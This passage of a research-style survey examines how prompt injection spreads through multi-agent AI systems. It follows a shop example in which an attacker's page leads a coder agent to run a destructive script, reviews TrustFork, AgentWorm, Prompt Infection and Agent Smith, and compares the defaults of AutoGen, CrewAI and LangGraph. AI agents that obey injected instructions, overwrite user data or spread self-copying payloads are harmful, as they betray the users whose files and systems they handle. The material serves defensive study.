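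Older evidence also suggests that models don't especially trust other agents. In the money games of *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to players described as human than to players described as agents. However, sending money in a game is very different from running a command, and the models are old. An agent could also be wary of machines in general and still obey one that appears to be its manager.

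### When a label decides whom the orchestrator believes

The shop's orchestrator is a receiving agent too, because it has to decide what to do with reports it can't fully check. In a larger system, an orchestrator may also have to choose between conflicting reports. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using a benchmark called TrustFork.

In each TrustFork task, an orchestrator works with four subagents. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must authorise a subagent to do so. One subagent secretly aims to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or gain more control over the work. The other three serve the user. In one task, the user wants to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool whose script deletes every cache directory. One subagent may recommend running the tool while another warns against it.

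The benchmark has 1,890 tasks built from thirty scenarios. Mao and colleagues ran them on sixteen systems. These systems combine eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with three programs for running agents (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). They kept the 27,826 runs in which the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents.

When one subagent gave a risky response and another subagent's evidence contradicted it, the orchestrator still adopted that response, or let the risky subagent act, in 72.0% of cases. Mao and colleagues call this the captured authority rate, and it ranged from 48.0% to 100% across the systems.

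The 72.0% rate covers only the runs in which a contradiction appeared, not all 27,826. The paper lists 760 runs in which authority persisted after a contradiction, under 3% of the total, so the rate is probably based on a small part of the data. It is also an unweighted average of the sixteen systems' rates, so a system with few contradictions counts as much as one with many.

Missing information alone does not seem to explain why the receiving agent complies. In the OpenCode systems, Mao and colleagues looked at tasks in which the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one of them recommended a dangerous action. A safer response was available in 84.0% of these tasks, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

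Mao and colleagues changed the subagents' labels to find out what the orchestrator relied on instead. Some labels show whether a subagent belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna is in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed.

Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on what happened to the files. The share of tasks in which the risky response governed execution rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. A label seems to influence whom the orchestrator asks more than what it finally permits. Some of the change could also come from the models behind the subagents, because in the paper's worked examples those models change along with the label.

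The shop's attacker benefits from whatever authority the researcher's name has, because his false claim reaches the orchestrator under that name. This is true even though he can't rename the researcher and the orchestrator has no second researcher to choose instead.

### High capture, low harm

The systems that followed contradicted advice most often did not end in the worst state. Under OpenCode, Kimi K3 had a higher capture rate than GPT-5.6 Sol (92.0% versus 48.6%) but a lower final harm score (12.6 versus 20.5).

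The harm score is an average rating, not the percentage of runs that did damage. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated the final state of each run on a scale that Mao and colleagues convert to 0–100. Kimi K3's score of 12.6 means that its runs ended, on average, near the safe end of that scale. The score covers all valid runs, while the capture rate covers only runs with a contradiction.

An orchestrator can also favour a risky response without carrying out its dangerous part. In one Kimi K3 run, the user asked for a copy of an external code repository. The risky subagent found an installer that downloads an executable and alters startup files, but still recommended going ahead. The orchestrator gave this response the most weight, but refused to make the copy and asked for an address it could verify. The run scored zero for harm.

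Mao and colleagues seem right to argue that a low harm score therefore doesn't prove that the orchestrator decides well. The shop's owner also can't tell from a high capture rate how likely she is to lose her records.

### Three defences against misplaced trust

Mao and colleagues tested three defences while the agents ran, all with Minimax M3 as the orchestrator. The first hides the subagents' identities behind neutral labels and removes model names from their replies. The second, *attestation*, checks each subagent against a trusted list and shows the orchestrator the confirmed identity. The third blocks every change to the files until the subagent has made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence.

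The final harm scores were as follows, with lower scores better.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hidden identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attested identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding identities was the most effective defence overall. It improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of measure and program, and the orchestrator missed fewer risks under all three programs. But final harm rose slightly under OpenCode and Pi, so the defence helped the orchestrator handle the evidence better without reliably reducing harm to the files.

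Attestation raised harm under all three programs, though barely under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation leaves the label in place and makes it more credible. Confirming which model wrote a recommendation doesn't make the recommendation safe. In the shop, attestation would confirm that the report came from the researcher, which was not in doubt.

The compulsory check made little difference to harm, and under OpenCode it raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. The check's usefulness depends on the evidence available to it. Without added defences, the orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks. Under OpenClaw, the check made six of the eight measures worse.

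Correction also works better when it comes early. In OpenCode tasks where all four subagents replied and contradicting evidence arrived, risk still spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator changed its mind before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained 96.1% of the time. Reading the repair script without running it could therefore save the shop's records if the coder notices that the script overwrites them, but inspecting the folder after the damage would be too late.

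### Do newer models resist better?

Some models resist these attacks. Ying and colleagues recorded no malicious tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it acted as a subordinate agent, and the same model detected most of Malla and Siby's attempts to trap agents in a loop. In TrustFork, the stronger model in each family changed course after new evidence more quickly than the cheaper one. Applying the 2025 figures from Lupinacci and colleagues to a current model without testing it probably overstates the risk for at least some models.

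Being new does not reliably protect a model, though. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made malicious tool calls in about a third of Ying and colleagues' tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed contradicted advice about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of zero may overstate its resistance, because it comes from a fixed set of 49 tasks that nobody had tailored to defeat it. Claude 4 Sonnet also looked fully resistant until the researchers tried more prompts.

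None of these experiments tests a 2026 model in the coder's exact position. TrustFork plants the risky goal in a subagent's own instructions, which an attacker who controls only one web page can't do, and it studies how the orchestrator chooses among advisers more than how a coder responds to a brief. The tasks in *Delegated Misalignment* are openly hazardous, so a model can recognize and refuse them. The shop's coder is asked to repair an index before converting some files, so a model that had learned to refuse every openly harmful request, from people and agents alike, could still run that script.

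## What do AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph do by default?

In the shop described so far, the coder reads only the orchestrator's brief. But if a developer builds the same crew as an AutoGen group chat and keeps the default settings, the coder may read the text of the attacker's page itself.

Six questions are useful for comparing the frameworks: what text the next agent receives, who chooses that agent, whether agents can delegate to one another, which agents can run code and where, whether a person has to approve anything, and what remains after the run.

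A *default* is what happens when the developer leaves a setting alone. Tutorials can give the wrong idea of the defaults because their examples often switch on options that are normally off. Some settings, especially in LangGraph, have no default, and the developer has to supply a value before the program will run.

### What AutoGen agents read

AutoGen calls a group of agents a *team*. Microsoft's reference page *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes four ready-made kinds. In a round-robin chat, the agents speak in a fixed order and publish each message to all the others. A selector chat works the same way, except that a language model picks the next speaker after every message. In a Swarm, the current speaker chooses the next one by sending a hand-off message. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator manages the conversation and revises the plan when the work stalls.

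Because AutoGen broadcasts messages, the order in which agents act doesn't limit what they read. This is easy to miss in GraphFlow, an experimental feature that lets the developer draw a graph of which agent follows which. Microsoft explains in its guide for developers leaving AutoGen that the graph's lines control only whose turn comes next, while every message still goes to every agent. If a developer draws a line from the researcher to the orchestrator and another from there to the coder, the coder still receives the researcher's messages. Moving the researcher into a smaller team inside the main one doesn't isolate it either, because AutoGen also broadcasts the inner team's messages to the outer team.

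A second default determines what the researcher broadcasts. In AutoGen 0.7.3, the standard agent makes at most one round of tool calls and then returns the tool's output as its reply, according to Microsoft's *Agents*. If the tool fetches a web page, the reply is the page's text. The developer can set `reflect_on_tool_use=True` to add another model call, in which the agent reads the output and writes its own reply.

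These two defaults together imply that every agent in the team receives the fetched page in full, before any model has summarised it. Microsoft doesn't say this explicitly. It recommends the extra step for tools whose output is not well-formed natural language, for readability rather than security. A developer following this advice would have no reason to turn the step on for a page about a till's file format, which is already in natural language.

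The extra step is off by default, but Microsoft's own tutorial turns it on in an example that fetches the Wikipedia article on Seattle. A developer who copies that example gets a researcher that writes summaries. The tutorial's basic search example leaves the step off, so a researcher copied from it forwards whatever its tool returns.

### How AutoGen chooses the next agent

In an AutoGen selector chat, a model chooses which agent acts next, based on a list of the agents' roles and the conversation so far. If the researcher agent has broadcast the attacker's page, the attacker's text is in that model's context, which is the condition for control-flow hijacking.

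The developer can replace this model with an ordinary function. The text of a message can't influence a function that checks only who spoke last, but it can influence one that searches messages for certain words. In an example in the migration guide, a reviewer's message goes on to an editor if it contains the word "approve", so a message that began "I cannot approve this" would also pass. The example is only meant to demonstrate the feature, but developers may well copy the pattern into a system that reads the web.

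A Swarm is the AutoGen team in which agents delegate directly to one another. The developer lists the agents that each one may hand over to. If the researcher's list includes the coder, the researcher can pass it the task without going through an orchestrator, as the web-surfing agent did in Trail of Bits' demonstration with Google's kit. If the list includes only the orchestrator, the researcher can't start the coder, but the coder still reads the researcher's messages.

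Magentic-One stops after 20 turns by default and makes a new plan after three stalls. The other three teams have no turn limit, and Microsoft warns that they run indefinitely without a stopping condition. They would therefore have no built-in limit to stop an attack that makes agents pass a task in circles, like Malla and Siby's Telephone Loop in CrewAI.

### Where AutoGen runs code

A developer can give an ordinary AutoGen agent a shell as one of its tools. AutoGen also has a specialised agent, `CodeExecutorAgent`, for running code. In an early version, shown in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*, this agent contains no language model. It runs every code block it finds in the text messages it has received and replies with the output. Microsoft expects developers to pair it with another agent that writes the code.

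This design is risky in a team that broadcasts messages. Suppose the researcher's report quotes the attacker's repair script as a block of code. The executor receives the report along with the other agents. On its next turn, it runs the script without a model first deciding whether it should, even if the orchestrator left the script out of its brief.

Turning on the extra step for the researcher makes this more likely. The early executor looks for code only in messages of the type "text". Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent* gives written replies that type and raw tool output a different one. The researcher would therefore trigger this version of the executor directly by writing a report that includes the script, but not by forwarding the whole page.

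AutoGen's position on where code should run has changed several times. *Code execution in docker* (2024), preserved by AG2, a project that later split from AutoGen, describes the rule of January 2024. AutoGen ran code in Docker, a widely used program for containers, and stopped with an error if Docker wasn't running, unless the developer chose to run code directly on their own machine. The early version of `CodeExecutorAgent` instead requires the developer to supply an executor, and Microsoft only recommends that it be a Docker one.

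Microsoft later tightened this again. The release notes for version 0.7.2, published on 7 August 2025 and copied in NewReleases' *github microsoft/autogen python-v0.7.2*, list Docker as the new default for Magentic-One and a new approval option for `CodeExecutorAgent`. The code history of AutoGen (2025) records a 17 September change titled "Add security warnings and default to DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor", which went into version 0.7.5. Two systems that both use "AutoGen 0.7" can therefore run the same code in different places.

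### Approval and leftover text in AutoGen

Microsoft says in the migration guide that an AutoGen team runs continuously once started, with no built-in way to pause for human input. The reference page does list a pause function, but it is experimental, and by default an agent does nothing when the program calls it. The page also includes an example in which an agent hands over to the user, but this happens only if the model decides to ask for help. Neither feature requires a person to review a script before it runs.

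AutoGen 0.7.2 added an approval option to `CodeExecutorAgent`. The developer can supply a function that accepts or rejects code before the agent runs it, and this function can ask a person. The option doesn't cover other agents, such as a coding agent that uses an ordinary shell tool.

After a run, the team keeps its history in memory until the program resets it. If the owner leaves the program open and then asks for a chart of last year's sales, the agents still have the attacker's page in their context. Closing the program clears the history, unless the application has saved the team's state and loads it later.

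### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft has stopped developing new features for AutoGen. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, the company says AutoGen will still get bug fixes and security patches, but customers should plan to move to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. AutoGen's README describes the project as "community managed". The latest release listed by AutoGen (2025) is version 0.7.5, from 30 September 2025. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026.

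The successor changes several defaults that matter in the shop. An agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer, so the researcher would normally return a written report instead of the raw page. Agents also don't retain earlier conversations unless the application gives them a session to store the history.

The largest change is that messages in an Agent Framework *workflow* travel only along connections the developer has defined. If the researcher is connected to the orchestrator but not to the coder, the coder doesn't receive the researcher's report. Some nodes in the graph can be ordinary functions instead of agents, so a developer could put a fixed check between two agents.

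A workflow can pause and wait for a person's answer. The developer can also require approval for particular tools, as in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*. For automatic checks, the framework has *middleware*, which is code that runs before or after each action and can block it. In the migration guide's example, the middleware blocks any tool call whose arguments contain the word "password". That wouldn't stop a script that overwrites sales records, so the shop's developer would have to write their own rule.

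But moving to the new framework doesn't automatically narrow what the coder reads. The guide tells developers to replace a round-robin chat with a ready-made sequential workflow, in which each agent adds its output to a shared conversation. The new framework also has a group chat, and Microsoft's *Group Chat Orchestration* confirms that all agents in it see the full history. A developer who translates an AutoGen team line by line can end up with much the same exposure.

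The new framework can also save *checkpoints*, records from which a run can resume, if the developer provides somewhere to store them. They include messages that one agent has sent and another hasn't yet read. If the shop's run crashed just after the orchestrator wrote its brief, resuming from a checkpoint would deliver the same brief to the coder.

### CrewAI

CrewAI organises work around tasks. The developer writes a list of tasks, and a *process* determines who does them and in what order.

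In the sequential process, the crew works through its task list in order. CrewAI's *How is task execution handled in the hierarchical process?* explains that each task's output serves as context for the next. A crew for the shop would need only two tasks, one to find out how the format works and one to convert the files. The researcher's report goes straight into the coder's context without an orchestrator rewriting it. The developer fixed the order when writing the list, so no model decides whether the coder should act next.

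This prevents a false error message from bringing in the coder early or adding a new task to the list. But the coder is already due to run a script, and it reads the researcher's account of the "repair" word for word, which leaves another way to attack the system.

The developer can change which earlier results a task receives. According to codehalwell's *Task API and process types*, a third-party guide, an empty context list stops a task from receiving any earlier outputs. This would protect the shop's coder from the page but also leave the coder without the field order and the date format. CrewAI also lets a task return JSON, a standard format with named fields, as well as plain text. A report with separate fields for the date format and the field order leaves less room for an unexpected repair step, unless one of the fields accepts free text.

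The hierarchical process is closer to the shop's setup. A manager model plans the work, assigns each task to an agent that seems able to do it, and checks the results. The developer has to specify which model acts as manager. The coder acts on the manager's assignment. Like the shop's orchestrator, the manager never receives the page, so its check is unlikely to expose the false repair step.

Agents in a sequential crew can also pass work to one another. According to CrewAI's documentation for version 1.15.20, an agent can do this if the developer has set `allow_delegation` to `True`, and CrewAI then sets up delegation automatically in any crew with several agents. The setting matters most for the researcher. A researcher that can delegate can ask the coder to run something while it is still reading the attacker's page, before the conversion task has begun. The researcher doesn't need to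 delegate in the shop, so a careful developer would explicitly set `allow_delegation` to `False` for it.

Whether a CrewAI agent can run code depends on its tools. In the shop, the developer gives the coder a shell tool, and that tool determines whether commands run in a container or directly on the machine. The developer would also have to add a step for the owner to approve commands before they run. Reviewing the coder's final answer is too late, because the script has already run by then.

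CrewAI's *memory*, which lets agents keep information from one task to another, is off unless the developer sets `memory=True`. CrewAI caches the results of tool calls by default so that agents don't have to repeat them. An agent that requests the attacker's page again may therefore get the stored copy.

### LangGraph

LangGraph leaves more of the design to the developer than AutoGen and CrewAI do. The developer defines a *state object* (a set of named fields) and writes *nodes*, which are functions or agents that read the state and return changes to it. The developer also decides the order in which nodes run, either with fixed connections or with a function or model that chooses the next node.

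Each field in LangGraph's state can have a *reducer*, a rule for merging in the changes that nodes return. If a field has no reducer, the new value replaces the old one. For a list of messages, developers usually pick a reducer that adds new messages to the end of the list.

These choices determine what the coder reads. If the researcher, orchestrator and coder all read and write one `messages` field, with a reducer that keeps everything, the coder gets the whole transcript, much as it would in an AutoGen team. If the orchestrator instead writes its instructions to a separate `brief` field, and the coder's node passes only that field to the model, the coder gets only the brief. Both are ordinary LangGraph programs, and neither is the default.

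LangChain also publishes a ready-made hub-and-spoke system called the *supervisor*, which does have defaults. A supervisor model assigns work to the other agents, which share a message history. In LangChain's *create_supervisor*, an agent that finishes its work adds only its last message to that history by default. The other setting, `full_history`, adds everything, including the text of any pages the researcher opened. The coder could then read the attacker's page itself instead of just the researcher's report about it.

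The supervisor chooses the next agent based on its prompt. In the example in LangChain's *langgraph-supervisor*, the prompt tells the model to use the research agent for current events and the maths agent for maths problems. Nothing forces the model to follow these instructions, and they are in the same context as the research agent's reports.

LangChain now has a guide for moving away from this package. LangChain tells developers to wrap each subagent as a tool that a main agent can call, and to specify in each wrapper what the subagent sends back. Developers who want the old choice between the last message and the full history have to rebuild it themselves. Putting this decision in the code makes it easier to review, but reviewers have to read each wrapper because two LangGraph systems with the same structure can expose the coder to very different amounts of text.

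The developer also decides whether agents can delegate work or run code. A subagent can call the coder only if the developer has given it a tool or connection to do so, and a coder can run commands only if it has a tool that runs them.

LangGraph's `interrupt` function pauses a run for a person's input wherever the developer places it. In the shop, the useful place is just before the coder's shell runs a command. LangGraph can also save checkpoints of the state, but only if the developer adds a component to store them. A checkpoint saves everything in the state, including the attacker's text, so a later run that continues from it starts with that text.

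### The three frameworks compared

The table covers AutoGen 0.7, CrewAI 1.15.20 and LangChain's ready-made supervisor for LangGraph. "Developer" means the developer has to make the choice or add the feature.

| Question | AutoGen teams | CrewAI | LangGraph supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the next agent receive? | Every message from every agent. The researcher's message is raw tool output by default. | Sequential: the previous task's output. Hierarchical: the manager's assignment. | A shared history. Each agent adds its last message by default. |
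| Who chooses the next agent? | A fixed order, a model, the current speaker or an orchestrator, depending on the team | Sequential: the developer's list of tasks. Hierarchical: a manager model. | The supervisor model |
| Can agents delegate to each other? | In a Swarm, to the agents on their list | If `allow_delegation` is `True` | Developer |
| Who can run code, and where? | `CodeExecutorAgent`, or any agent with a shell tool. Magentic-One uses Docker by default since 0.7.2. | Developer, through the agent's tools | Developer, through the agent's tools |
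| Does a person have to approve? | No. An approval function is available for `CodeExecutorAgent`. | Developer | Developer, with `interrupt` |
| What remains after the run? | The team's history, until a reset or the end of the program | Memory only if the developer turns it on | Saved state only if the developer adds storage |

### What the shop's coder would read

Suppose the developer builds the shop's crew in each framework, and the researcher opens the attacker's page each time. The coder's context also holds its own instructions and its view of the sales folder, which are the same in all three frameworks.

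| System | What the coder reads about the conversion | Is the attacker's page there in full? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen round-robin or selector chat, default researcher | The owner's request, the page, and the orchestrator's message | Yes |
| AutoGen round-robin or selector chat, researcher that writes replies | The owner's request, the researcher's report, and the orchestrator's message | No |
| CrewAI, sequential | The developer's description of the conversion task, and the researcher's report | No |
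| CrewAI, hierarchical | The task as the manager assigns it, with the findings the manager includes | No |
| LangGraph supervisor, default | The owner's request, the researcher's last message, and the supervisor's hand-off | No |
| LangGraph supervisor, `full_history` | The same, plus the researcher's tool calls and their results | Yes |
| LangGraph, subagents as tools | The request that the main agent writes for the coder, if the wrapper passes on nothing else | No |

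Only the last row and the hierarchical crew match the shop described earlier, where an orchestrator decides what the coder sees. In the default AutoGen chat, the coder still sees the index repair step and its script earlier in its context, even if the orchestrator leaves the repair out of its brief.

The repair step can still reach the coder in all seven systems, either in the page itself or in the researcher's report. The systems differ mainly in whether the coder sees the attacker's exact words. In the two rows marked "yes", it does, so the attacker can write for it directly. In the others, he depends on at least one model to repeat his claim, although a script is likely to arrive unchanged.

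Reading the full page also has advantages. The coder can see that the repair step comes from a stranger's website, and it may notice something odd that a summary would have left out, as Opus 5 did when it read Wang and Mannby's forged record itself. But the shop's page has no flaw as visible as the one in that forgery, and reading it in full also exposes the coder to any instruction the attacker has hidden there.

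### The maintainers' warnings

AutoGen's older *Code Executors* tutorial says running code directly on the host machine is suitable "for development and testing" but "not ideal for production". For `CodeExecutorAgent`, Microsoft recommends a Docker container so that model-written code runs in isolation. It also warns that AutoGen's standard agent is a "kitchen sink" agent meant for prototypes and teaching, and that developers should understand its design and may then want to write their own. Developers using AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for building agent teams, are responsible for authentication and security, according to the README.

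AutoGen's Docker page of January 2024 gives the maintainers' clearest case for leaving these decisions to the application. They accepted that first-time users might not care about isolation and gave them easy ways to turn off the Docker requirement. But they still wanted the default to make users aware of the choice, "prompting them to think about the security implications of running code locally".

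A good argument for this position is that framework maintainers don't know whether a page is the developer's own documentation or a stranger's website, or whether a coder should be able to change a given folder. If AutoGen kept all web text away from agents with a shell, the shop's crew couldn't do its job. A team that analyses its own files in a disposable container may not need an approval step.

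The argument is weaker when developers don't know they are making a choice. The 2024 Docker rule stopped the program with an error, so developers couldn't run code on their own machines without first deciding to. AutoGen gives no such error when a researcher agent forwards a web page to an agent with a shell. This behavior results from two defaults documented on separate pages, and the documentation presents the one about tool output as a formatting matter.

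## When does shared context turn one compromise into a compromise of the whole group?

In an AutoGen group chat with default settings, every agent in the shop may read the attacker's page, but he doesn't necessarily control them all. An agent is *exposed* when the attacker's text, or another agent's restatement of it, is in its context. It *complies* when it does something because of that text, such as repeating a claim, assigning a task or running a script. *Harm* is an effect outside the agents that the attacker wanted, such as the loss of the sales records.

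An investigator can find exposure in the logs. Compliance is harder to establish, because an agent might have done the same thing without the attacker's text. Researchers can test for it by running a task many times with the malicious page and many times with a clean version, then comparing each agent's actions. They can then define "the whole group is compromised" in testable terms, as every agent complying within a stated number of turns.

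By this definition, the attack on the shop can compromise the whole group in one pass, because all three agents act on the false repair step. But the owner loses her records only because of what the coder does. Ten compromised agents that can only write advertising copy could do less damage than one with shell access.

### Where the text stays

How many agents the attacker's text reaches, and for how long, depends on where the system keeps it.

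In a group chat, every agent receives the transcript again on each turn. The attacker's text stays there until the program clears the history, or cuts or summarises the oldest part because the chat has outgrown the model's context. Deleting the researcher's message may not be enough, because other agents may have repeated the repair step in their replies.

In a *state object* with separate fields, the coder is exposed only when the orchestrator copies the repair step into the field the coder reads. New research may later overwrite the researcher's field, but the step remains in the coder's field and in any saved checkpoint until someone replaces or deletes those too.

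*Long-term memory* is a store of notes that agents load or search in later sessions. If the researcher saves a note that old till files need an index repair, the system may retrieve it months later, when the owner finds a second folder of records. The attacker's page may no longer exist by then. Ending the session doesn't remove the note, so someone has to find and delete it. Chu warns that both the moment of storage and the later misbehaviour can look normal. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that persist across sessions.

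*Shared files* can also expose agents outside the group. The coder might save its conversion notes beside the spreadsheets, and the owner might send the folder to her accountant, whose assistant opens the notes. The malicious text lasts as long as any copy of the file does. Clearing an agent's memory removes the text only until the agent next opens the file.

### A small model of the odds

To see how the arrangement of agents changes the result, suppose that each agent that reads the attacker's text has an illustrative 30% chance of complying.

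Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of complying with the payload. If the payload has to succeed at three successive hand-offs and the agents respond independently, it gets through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, or 2.7%. If five independent agents read the same transcript and the attacker needs only one of them to comply, the chance that all five decline is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the attack succeeds about 83% of the time. If the five always respond alike, it succeeds 30% of the time, the same as with a single agent.

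Agents that run on the same model fall between these extremes. They share their training, so a text that gets past one of them is more likely to get past the others. But they have different instructions and contexts, and most programs add some randomness to a model's choice of words. We can represent this simply by assuming that the agents respond alike in half of all attacks and independently in the other half.

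| Outcome | Always independent | Alike in half of attacks | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents in a chain comply | 2.7% | 16% | 30% |
| At least one of five readers complies | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| All five readers comply | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

When five agents read the same context, similarity between them makes it less likely that at least one complies with an attack, but far more likely that all of them do. Similarity also makes an attack more likely to get through a chain of agents. Giving each agent a different model therefore makes it easier for an attacker to find one that complies, but harder to compromise the whole group.

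Which row matters depends on the agents' tools. If any of the five could run the repair script, the owner should worry about the second row. If only the coder can run it, letting the other four agents read the attacker's claim doesn't directly raise the risk to her records, although any of them might repeat the claim and make it look better supported.

Repeated turns also raise the risk. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of complying on each turn, it would comply within five turns 83% of the time and within ten turns 97% of the time. Real turns are not fully independent, because the agent sees earlier turns in the transcript. Seeing its own refusal may lead it to decline again, but seeing that another agent has since treated the repair step as settled may make it more likely to comply.

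*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated attempts raised the infection rate, but by less than independent attempts would have. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect another. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% after the first attempt and 78% after all of them, compared with about 90% if the attempts had been independent. With GLM-5, it rose only from 48% to 56%, compared with 86% for independent attempts. The comparison is rough because the infected agent tried again only if the payload had failed to get into the target's settings, so attacks that failed at a later stage were not retried.

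### Prompts that copy themselves

A payload can travel through a chain of agents only if each agent repeats enough of it. An attacker can write the payload as a *self-replicating prompt*, which instructs every agent that reads it to include the prompt in its output.

Morris II spread a self-copying prompt between email assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) later applied the idea to agents inside one system. Its prompt has four parts. One makes the agent abandon its task, and another assigns malicious actions to agents according to their roles. A third collects data as the prompt moves between agents, and the last instructs each agent to copy the whole prompt into its reply.

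One study tested a self-replicating prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user instructions. The first agent opened an email, PDF or web page containing the prompt, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the answer. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history, from the agents before it, than when all the agents shared the complete history. With a partial history, the attack ends if one agent fails to copy the prompt, whereas agents with the complete history can still read it in an earlier message.

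Copying also gives each agent more to do. When agents shared their whole history, a simpler prompt that didn't copy itself outperformed the self-copying one by 8.48% on average as the number of agents grew, in a data theft that required one agent to fetch records and another to send them out. With partial histories, the simpler prompt rarely got past two agents.

Lee and Tiwari then built simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They infected the first agent by overwriting its instructions, which the shop's attacker can't do. The prompt reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of ten and 6.3 turns in a town of twenty. Doubling the population added less than two turns because every newly infected agent also spread the prompt.

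This happened only after a change to the prompt. Each agent could retrieve only three memories at a time, which the system selected by importance, relevance and how recently the agent had used them. GPT-4o rated the original prompt's importance at 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. The revised prompt also included a request for the highest importance score, which the rating model gave it.

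### The infectious image

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a picture instead of text. They simulated agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that can process images. In each round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to its partner, which saved the image in its own album.

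The researchers adjusted the pixels of one image so that agents would tend to pick it and any agent that processed it would produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. They put the image in the album of one agent in a group of 256. By the sixteenth round, 81 to 91% of the agents were producing the sentence, depending on how visible the pixel changes were and how varied the conversations were. Written prompts that asked agents to spread the same kind of content infected none of them. The image had an advantage because agents passed it on as a file, without rewording it.

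The paper is best known for a simulation with a million agents, nearly all of which produced the harmful sentence before round 32. Its title accurately refers to a single image, but the researchers placed that image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time.

Gu and colleagues also worked out when an outbreak ends. Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner when asking a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. In each round, *c* changes by about

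β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

The division by two is there because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. If β is no more than twice γ, the image eventually disappears. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents had the image at first. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, for example, it would settle at 75%. A defender can therefore end an outbreak without making any agent immune, if agents lose the image fast enough relative to how often they pass it on.

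The simulation also shows why exposure and harm should be counted separately. When the researchers changed only a very thin border of the image, some versions still spread quickly from album to album, but many agents carrying them didn't produce the harmful sentence. Some produced a similar sentence that the strict scoring didn't count.

Mixing models didn't help in this case. When half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP, nearly all of both halves became infected. The researchers had prepared the image for both models, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can't find out which models a system uses. The agents also had no work to do and no tools, so the simulation is a better guide to how a payload can spread than to how often real systems would be harmed.

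### Worms among personal assistants

The 2026 studies are about assistants that run for weeks and keep their own memory and files. Several use OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant that can use a shell, edit files and join group chats. An attack that copies itself among such assistants resembles a *worm*, malware that spreads between computers on its own.

Zhang and colleagues built AgentWorm, an attack that spreads through group chat messages. An infected assistant posts a link, recommends an add-on package or pastes the payload directly. If the attack works, the receiving assistant writes the payload into a settings file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The assistant then carries out the attacker's action at each restart and passes the payload on in later chats.

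The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the payload stayed in the file, ran after a restart and went out in a later message. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks using add-on packages succeeded most often, in 82% of trials. In a separate test, the payload was still in the settings file after five restarts in all 90 infections.

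They also followed chains of infection for up to five *hops*, or passes from one assistant to the next. The average chain lasted 4.8 hops when the assistants recommended a package, 4.1 when they posted a link and 3.0 when they pasted the text. These tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the easiest of the five models to infect.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw assistants. Even if people cleaned half of the infected assistants in every cycle, 37 to 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. This calculation assumes that each assistant meets five others per cycle and that the laboratory success rate holds each time. With one contact per cycle and the same cleaning rate, the worm would die out. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because real chats contain other messages and people may notice strange requests.

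In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe an attack in which a message leads an agent to write the payload into a file, such as its list of pending tasks. The agent's program rereads that file on a schedule, which returns the payload to the model's context without a new message from the attacker. The agent then posts the payload to a channel where other agents read it. Zha and Wang argue that rereading is the dangerous step, because a payload in a file does nothing until a model that can act receives it again.

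The paper reports chains of three agents in each of three frameworks, and one chain that crossed from one framework to another. As in the shop, the attack also moved from an agent that could only use files and messages to an agent with a shell, which carried out the attacker's actions. The paper withholds the frameworks' names while the maintainers work on fixes. Its results are good evidence that the route exists but weak evidence of how often it works, because it reports most of them as yes or no and gives a 100% compliance rate for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the number of trials.

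### Spread through ordinary documents

Each assistant in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) belongs to one simulated user and has a private memory, and the assistants never exchange messages. The users ask their assistants to read, write and edit documents, then share those documents with one another.

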